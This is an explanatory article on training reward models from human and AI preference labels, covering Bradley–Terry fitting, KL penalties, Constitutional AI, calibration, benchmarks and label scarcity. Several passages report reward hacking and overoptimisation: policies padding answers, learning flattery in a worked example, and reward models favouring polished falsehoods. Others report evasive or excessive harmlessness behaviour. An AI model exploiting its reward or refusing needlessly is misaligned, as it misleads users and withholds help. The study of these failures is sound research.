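# Human and AI preference labels for training reward models: reliability when data are scarce and people disagree

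## How preference labels become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators read pairs of responses and say which of the two is better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single score that can be used to predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they train the language model by trial and error to write responses that score highly. The method became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model replaces the annotators.

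Both methods exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but no similar program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can judge that. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. Learning from these comparisons, however, requires a long chain of inference. The language model is trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on the annotators' judgments, so an error in the scores can become a recurring behavior in the finished assistant. The reliability of the scores depends on the labels and on what happens to them at each step.

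### Collecting the comparisons

A newly pretrained language model only continues text, so it may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of questions with good answers. This produces the first version of the policy, the usual name for the language model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

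The policy samples its responses from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Developers sample two responses, and an annotator marks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. When asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second reply. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one preference pair.

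This kind of label shows only which response the annotator preferred, so both may be right or both wrong. Many annotation forms use finer scales, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary choice before they train the reward model. The training data then no longer distinguish a near tie from a clear win.

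The model that writes the responses also matters, because models write differently and the reward model will have to score the policy's text. The usual advice is therefore to collect comparisons on responses from the current policy or a closely related model, which means that labels become less useful as the policy changes.

### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained or fine-tuned language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. The model turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numerical features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and a weighted sum of these features is the response's score, r(x, y).

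Annotators supply choices, though, and no scores. To get from one to the other, developers use an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the reward gap, the difference between their two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

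The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Fitting consists of finding the scores under which the observed labels were most probable. For each preference pair the training program computes

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

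and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average over all pairs. Minimising this average is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the labels. Suppose the model puts the preferred response 1 point ahead. The loss is then 0.31. If it puts the rejected response 1 point ahead, the loss is 1.31. The force with which a pair pulls on the reward gap equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training works hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong. This is sensible when the label is right. When the annotator slipped, it means that the mistaken label pulls harder than a correct one would have.

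Liu and colleagues show that, with the features held fixed, fitting a reward model to preference labels is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A large body of statistical theory therefore applies, at least approximately. Real reward models also adjust the features as they train, which the simple theory leaves out. Most developers go through the preference data only once, partly to avoid overfitting.

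Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 5 to every score changes no prediction and no loss. Adding a different constant for each prompt also changes nothing, since the labels only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a recipe, written for different prompts, therefore does not show that the poem is better.

### Training the policy on the score

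The annotators' work is over at this point. The training program draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, the reward model gives the whole response a single score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The best-known algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps each update small.

Pursuing the score alone would be risky. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between responses that the starting policy was likely to write, and on very different text its scores are little better than guesses. A policy in free pursuit of reward will tend to find places where the guess is too high. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, give a mild example: their trained policies often ended summaries with superfluous full stops or spaces, possibly because the reward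 model happened to favour them. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart. For each response that the new policy writes, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀; the divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the policy now favours responses that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

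The number β sets the price of drift, and its effect is stronger than it may look. In theory the best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

so the old probability of each response is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take two responses that are equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. The same mistake in the reward model, in other words, can be a nuisance at one setting and take over the policy's behaviour at another.

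Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger N raises both the chance of a good response and the chance of one that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward of a response as β × log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Substituting this expression for r turns the Bradley–Terry loss into a loss on the policy itself, which ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

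### Letting an AI supply the labels

This mathematics does not require a person to make the comparison. RLAIF takes the label from an AI instead and leaves every later step unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe this as using the probability that an AI prefers A as a stand-in for the probability that a human does.

Lee and colleagues use a general-purpose language model as their AI labeler. Its prompt contains an introduction to the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text in question with both candidate responses, and finally an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researchers rescale the probabilities of "1" and "2" to add up to one. They then repeat the query with the responses in the opposite order and average the two results, because the order can sway an AI labeler.

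The outcome is a soft label, say 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. If p is the soft label for response A, the reward model's loss becomes

loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

where the gap is A's score minus B's. For p = 0.6 this loss is lowest when σ(gap) is also 0.6, that is, at a reward gap of about 0.41. A hard label of 1 has no such resting point, since a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further. Soft labels thus keep some of what is lost when developers turn an annotator's graded answer into a plain choice, provided that the labeler's probabilities mean what they appear to mean.

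After this, training proceeds as in RLHF. In Lee and colleagues' tests, human evaluators liked the resulting summaries and helpful dialogue about as well as those from a policy trained on human labels. The researchers also tried replacing the reward model with the AI labeler, which rated each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler assigned to each. This avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, but it requires a call to the labeler for every response generated in training.

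### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name RLAIF and gave the first large demonstration of the idea. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. Their earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared responses had rewarded evasion. In the new method, people wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applied them, so no person labelled any response as harmful or harmless.

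The first stage prepares the policy. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. It is then told to criticise its answer against one of 16 principles, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting on each of 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

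The second stage produces the preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate AI labeler receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the responses as options (A) and (B). One principle begins with the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", followed by an instruction to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The labeler's normalised probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" are the soft label. Drawing a new principle for each comparison made the reward model noticeably more robust than using the same one throughout.

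Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than two fifths of the labels. They used each kind of label for only one goal to test the technique cleanly, but noted that either goal could use both.

Their experiments also showed that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The researchers attributed this to the labeler's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gave 70% were right. The advantage disappeared when the labeler wrote out its reasoning before choosing, because the reasoning usually settled on one response and the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped every such label to between 40% and 60%. By the arithmetic above, this limited the target reward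 gap for any single pair to 0.41. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter in the online version of his book, Lambert writes that AI judging became dependable with GPT-4-class models, and that AI labelers now more commonly write out their reasoning before picking an answer. Each such choice is a hard label. To get a graded label, developers have to run the labeler several times on the same pair and count how often it picks each answer, which multiplies the cost.

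### What a label costs

AI labels replace human labels mainly because they cost less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least about $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from an AI. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper; Lambert's figures imply a hundred times or more. Lambert expects the difference to widen because the price of human labour stays roughly constant while AI models become better and cheaper.

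Human labels are slow as well. In Lambert's account, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and even a fairly small one may cost around $500,000. Much of the early data is unusable while the buyer and vendor settle what the instructions mean. An AI labeler can apply revised instructions overnight. For a university group, or a company that needs a reward model for a specialised field, the realistic choice is often between a few human labels and a very large number of AI labels.

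That choice raises three questions. The first is what happens to a reward model when labels are few and the policy soon writes responses unlike any that annotators have compared. The second is what the model's score means when annotators disagree. A reward gap of 1 fits both a group in which each person picks A 73% of the time and a group in which 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. The third is what the policy learns when the labels come from an AI, whose errors may be biased in the same direction on every pair, so that collecting more of its labels would not correct them.

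## What it means for a reward model to be reliable

A reward model can be called reliable in three senses. It can have high pairwise accuracy, which means it usually picks the response an annotator would pick. It can be calibrated, which means its predicted probabilities match how often annotators prefer each response. It can also be useful, which means a policy trained on its scores performs well, and researchers test this by training one. These properties often occur together, but a model can have any one of them without the others.

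### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs (labelled comparisons not used in training) on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing scores 50%. Most public rankings of reward models rely on this measure, which takes little compute because it does not require training a policy.

Even a good reward model's accuracy can look unimpressive when annotators disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI split its InstructGPT annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators whose labels were held out of training, and 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels were used in training. The annotators agreed with one another on only 72.6%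 of pairs, give or take 1.5 points.

A model may be able to do better than about 73%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites earlier simulations by Richie and colleagues showing that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's accuracy. The ceiling is the probability of the most popular answer, averaged over all pairs, and the agreement rate only narrows the range in which it could lie.

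To see why, take one pair and let p be the share of annotators who prefer response A. Let d = |2p − 1| be the majority's margin, which is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a 60:40 split and 1 when everyone agrees. The best possible predictor names the majority's favourite every time. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². In terms of the margin,

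best accuracy on the pair = (1 + d) / 2

agreement on the pair = (1 + d²) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% therefore fixes the average of d² at 0.46, but the ceiling depends on the average of d. If all pairs are equally contested, d is √0.46 = 0.68 on each of them, every pair splits 84:16, and the best predictor is right 84% of the time. At the other extreme, people all agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. The best predictor is then right on all of the first group and half of the second, for a total of 73%. For any mixture of pairs with agreement rate a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

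The InstructGPT reward model's accuracy of 72.4% may therefore have been close to the highest possible or more than ten points below it. To find out, developers need several labels for each pair to see which pairs people disagree on, but many datasets have only one.

This ceiling applies to a single label from an unknown member of the same pool of annotators. A model given the annotator's identity could exceed it wherever people differ consistently, and a test against the majority vote of several annotators would also have a higher ceiling. A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed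 with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A plausible reason is that a model fitted to many people's labels learns the majority view, while any one person sometimes departs from it.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, the gap also predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model is calibrated if these predictions match people's actual preference rates.

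The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the n test pairs into bins by predicted probability, for instance 50–60%, 60–70% and so on, and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, conf_b is the average predicted probability in that bin, and acc_b is the share of its pairs on which the prediction was right. Suppose a model gives its favoured response a 90% chance on 60 of 100 pairs and is right on 75% of those. On the other 40 pairs it says 60% and is right 60% of the time. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 points.

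The overconfidence in the first bin matters once a policy trains on the scores. A probability of 90% corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, while 75% corresponds to 1.1, so the model's gap is twice what the labels support. Under the previous section's formula, the best policy with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 9, when the labels justify multiplying them by only 3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 3.5 billion instead of 59,000. Halving the scores would correct the error on these pairs but leave every ranking, and therefore the model's accuracy, unchanged, so accuracy alone cannot reveal the problem.

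Developers can often correct this kind of error after training. In *WildReward* (2026), the developers passed the reward gap through a logistic function, σ(a × gap + b). They fitted a and b on half of a benchmark's pairs, and the ECE on the other half was less than 3%.

A poor model can still have a low ECE. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, a predictor can reach zero error by always predicting the average outcome. For preference pairs, the extreme case is a model that gives every response the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair. If the test includes each pair in both orders, as in *RewardUQ* (2026), the first response is preferred exactly half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot tell better responses from worse ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), makes this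 failure easier to detect. Lower scores are better, and the constant predictor gets 0.25, while a calibrated model that gives one response in every pair an 84% chance of being preferred would get 0.13. Where people disagree, even an ideal model cannot reach zero.

Averages can also hide opposite errors. If a model predicts 70% on both poems and programs but is right on 90% of the poems and 50% of the programs, the errors cancel in a bin with equal numbers of each, where the average accuracy is 70%.

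More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Their accuracies were 70%, 81% and 91%, and their calibration errors were 27%, 11% and 5%. These errors are for broad quality ratings (bad, normal, good), not preference probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) also found that accuracy and calibration were correlated across the public models on a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where one small slip can make a whole answer wrong.

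### Usefulness and overoptimisation

Accuracy and calibration measure a reward model's performance on a fixed set of responses, but the policy's responses change during reinforcement learning. A reward model is useful if the policy trained against it writes responses that people judge to be better.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* shows that a reward model can do well on a fixed set of comparisons and still become unreliable when a policy is trained against it. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons. To test whether reward models stayed reliable during policy training, the researchers split their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores were close early in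 training, but later the independent model's scores were lower. Since both models may share some mistakes, the true gap may have been wider.

Individual errors can suggest what a policy could exploit, even when they are too few to affect accuracy much. On a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the Anthropic reward model reached 86% accuracy, above a reported human average of 75%. But it was confidently wrong on a few pairs in which one response admitted ignorance and the other gave a polished but false explanation. One such explanation gave the total number of electors in American presidential elections as 270, when it is 538.

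Overoptimisation means optimising for a learned reward so far that true quality falls while the reward score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Detecting overoptimisation requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. The 2022 experiments therefore simulated the annotators with a "gold-standard" reward model, which labelled the pairs used to train a second reward model and later scored the policies. With reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting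 policy, then levelled off and fell. The next section covers how this depends on the number of labels.

The Anthropic researchers blamed overoptimisation for harmlessness when some of their early policies advised users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of unhappiness.

### Accurate models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving similar scores to the responses that the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that even an accurate model may then train the policy very slowly.

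Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average and less likely if it is below, and the size of the change depends on the distance from that average. When all the responses to a prompt score nearly the same, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance, which equals half the average squared reward gap between two responses drawn at random from the policy. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

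A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give all the likely ones nearly the same score, so accuracy puts no lower limit on the variance. Conversely, a model that ranks nearly all responses wrongly but gives a high score to one good response can improve the policy quickly. Razin and colleagues prove both results for a simplified policy in which every possible response has its own adjustable parameter. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because the variance depends on what the policy tends to write.

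Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would increase their variance, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them in an experiment. They used ArmoRM, a large existing reward model, as a substitute for true human preferences and relabelled a public dataset with it. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between responses written by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and comparisons between responses written by other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five.

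The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first passes over the data, a learned reward model even improved the policy more than ArmoRM did, although the experiment used ArmoRM to measure success. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and true improvement was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's own responses, the correlation was −0.28, but it was negative partly because of the artificial sixth model, and the calculation used only a handful of models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

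So accuracy still matters, and it matters more the longer training lasts, because true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and could later decline. The choice of responses used to measure accuracy also matters. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was right on 76% of pairs of such responses but only 59% of pairs from the policy, and models with this profile trained policies poorly.

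In a follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed that some mistakes in a reward do no harm and others help. For example, a prompt might have an excellent response with a true reward of 1, a decent one with 0.8, and many bad ones with −1. If the decent response is much more likely at the start, a policy trained on the true rewards first concentrates on it and can remain stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the decent response −1 moves the policy directly towards the excellent one, but pairwise accuracy would count this mistake the same as any other error.

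### What benchmark scores predict

Developers choosing among dozens of reward models cannot train a policy against each one, so they use benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Five categories test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". In that category, a model also earns credit for scoring right answers closer to each other than to wrong ones.

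These scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select among 16 responses from the same policy on seven standard language model tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses selected was 0.87.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge policies trained with different reward models. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-scoring response, as the preferred one, with another as the rejected one, and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the results. Four of the nine trained policies did no better than the original model, including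 the one trained with the largest reward model.

Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, a reward model's accuracy on earlier human votes best predicted its policy's popularity. They report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, PPE. For the original RewardBench, the correlation among these strong models was negative. With only nine models, however, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

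Best-of-N sampling and the DPO experiment are both favorable settings for accuracy as a measure, because they use only how the reward model ranks responses from the starting policy. The size of the gaps between scores has no effect, and the policy cannot learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes over many rounds of training. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

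Reinforcement learning removes these protections, and benchmark scores predict its results much less well. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train one policy against each of 17 reward models. A very low benchmark score did predict a poor outcome, but reward models scoring between 50 and 68 produced policies of about the same quality. Several high-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

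Later experiments gave similar results. When Shang and colleagues trained four policies against 13 reward models, the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A revised measure, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the overrated response still scores below the policy's average, usually correlated better but did not exceed 0.4 either. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better policy, and the reward model's susceptibility to exploitation mattered more. The policy wrote increasingly long answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

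Benchmarks that test whether a reward model can follow individual users' tastes predict best-of-N and PPO results even less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three such benchmarks, and the best had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The high correlation with best-of-N results in RewardBench 2 may therefore depend on tasks where most people would agree on the right answer.

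One recent measure has predicted the quality of the trained policy far better, though it applies only to reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the plain accuracy of such models on three benchmarks correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality. A stricter score, which also takes into account whether the stated reasons are sound, correlated at 0.95 on one of the three. The models' accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, too close together to show which models would train better policies.

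## How error grows when human labels are few

Suppose 20 people compare the same two responses and 15 of them prefer A. The estimated probability of preferring A is then p = 0.75, and the Bradley–Terry model converts it into a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)) = log 3, or 1.10. A different 20 people might easily have split 13 to 7 or 17 to 3. The share who prefer A varies between samples with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of labels, and a small change in that share shifts the gap by 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

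standard error of the reward gap = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

With 20 labels, the standard error is 0.52. The 95% interval for the reward difference extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.1 to 2.1, which corresponds to a preference probability between 52% and 89%. People in general may be almost indifferent between the two responses, or about nine in ten may prefer A. With β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of A by less than 3 at the lower end of the interval and by more than a billion at the upper end. With 200 labels, the standard error falls to 0.16 and the interval narrows to between 69% and 81%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so ten times as many labels reduce it only by a factor of about three.

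Few datasets come close to 20 labels per pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating p to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 97 labels. At a dollar or more per label, that is about $100 for one pair. With the usual single label, the estimate of the gap is infinite.

### Sharing labels between pairs

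Reward models can learn from single labels because what they learn from one pair carries over to others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response. Every label then helps to estimate the same d weights. If the comparisons vary in all the features, their result says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

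typical error in the gap ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² × n))

The left side is the root-mean-square error over the labelled pairs, and C is a constant. γ replaces p(1 − p) and is smaller when rewards can be larger. As before, error shrinks with the square root of n, but it now also grows with the number of features.

This bound applies to pairs like those that people have labelled. For a new pair whose features differ by the vector v, the error can be larger by a factor of

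√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ is the average, over the labelled pairs, of the feature difference multiplied by its own transpose. The factor is small if many labelled pairs differed in the same way as the new pair and large if few did. It is a measure of coverage.

A reward model can be accurate on held-out pairs and still be wrong about the responses that training later produces. In a made-up example with two features, correctness and flattery, 990 of 1,000 labelled pairs differ by one unit of correctness and 10 differ by one unit of flattery. People prefer the correct response 75% of the time and do not care about flattery. The fitted weight on correctness should be 1.10, with a standard error of 0.07. The weight on flattery should be 0, but its standard error is 0.63. An error in the flattery weight would barely affect accuracy on held-out pairs, because 99% of them do not involve flattery. But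 the policy can write responses with five units of flattery. If the fitted weight is one standard error too high, at +0.63, such a response gains 3.2 points, nearly three times what one unit of correctness adds, and reinforcement learning will make responses like it common.

No number of labels would have helped if the two responses in every labelled pair had been equally flattering. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only the weights that affect differences in reward. Someone with a small budget should therefore choose pairs carefully, and Zhu and colleagues point out that their bound suggests labelling the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

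They also prove that choosing the response with the highest fitted reward can fail however much data there is. In an example with four possible responses, the expected loss from this choice is at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1. The loss from a pessimistic rule, which ranks responses by a lower bound on their reward, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The bound describes how error scales but is too loose to predict its size. With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 10,000 comparisons, it would allow a typical error above 2.5 even if C were only 1, which would make a reward model useless. Real reward models do far better with that much data. A likely reason, which Zhu and colleagues mention, is that the features of meaningful text vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions. A language model learns those directions during pretraining, before it is trained on any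 preference labels.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons in varying mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained on only one of the two did much worse than chance on the other. Helpfulness labels favor responses that do what the user asks, but the better response to a harmful request is often a refusal, so models trained only on helpfulness had learned a rule that gave the wrong answer on such requests. More helpfulness labels would probably have made these models more confident in that rule.

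### Overoptimisation and the number of labels

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures how scarce labels affect a policy. In its experiments, a 6-billion-parameter "gold-standard" reward model from the InstructGPT project replaced human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers held back 10,000 pairs for testing. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on some or all of the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them. To isolate the effect of data in reinforcement learning, they fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of labelled pairs.

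With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). The average loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, so the models needed new comparisons, not just more training. Beyond about 2,000 comparisons, all the models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to start improving, but the researchers warned that this contradicted other results at OpenAI and might be specific to their set-up.

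Two formulas fitted the gold score R as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-N sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures how quickly optimisation first improves the true reward, and β, which is not the KL penalty from earlier, measures how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β), with a height of α² / (4β). Halving β would double both the improvement at the peak and how far the policy can move before the true reward starts to fall. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β did not follow as clean a trend with the amount of data as with the size of the reward model.

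Random error in the scores cannot produce the fall after the peak by itself. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When a policy selects responses with high scores, the expected share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of the gain in score is a gain in true reward. Fewer labels mean more noise and a smaller real share, but the true reward still rises whenever the score does. The researchers think the fall in true reward comes mainly from the policy leaving the range of responses on which the reward model was trained. In the earlier example, noise slows progress in the well-covered directions, and poor coverage lets the policy move the wrong way in the others.

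Collecting labels in several rounds, each on responses from the latest policy, should therefore help. If α and β stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, dividing the total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × log k.

Anthropic tested this idea with real annotators by training two reward models on helpfulness comparisons. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original assistant. The second learned from about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had selected by best-of-N, and 15,000 comparisons of responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Since the two datasets were about the same size, this advantage came from which responses people had compared.

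The threshold of 2,000 comparisons does not apply directly to human labels today. The threshold should be higher for people because, unlike the gold model, they label inconsistently. Current reward models start from much better language models, which should lower it. The gold model and the reward models trained on its labels also shared an architecture and may have shared mistakes, in which case the experiments understated the damage.

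### What more labels buy

Anthropic's reward models became more accurate roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, across models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each doubling of the data therefore added about the same number of percentage points of accuracy but required twice as many new comparisons as the previous doubling. The trend was cleaner for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two mixed together.

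*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds similarly slow growth in what a policy can gain. Its theory starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Even if the labels identified the best of these perfectly, it would only be the best of 2M random draws, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. If K is the KL divergence that the developers allow and s is the standard deviation of the true reward, then

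expected gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

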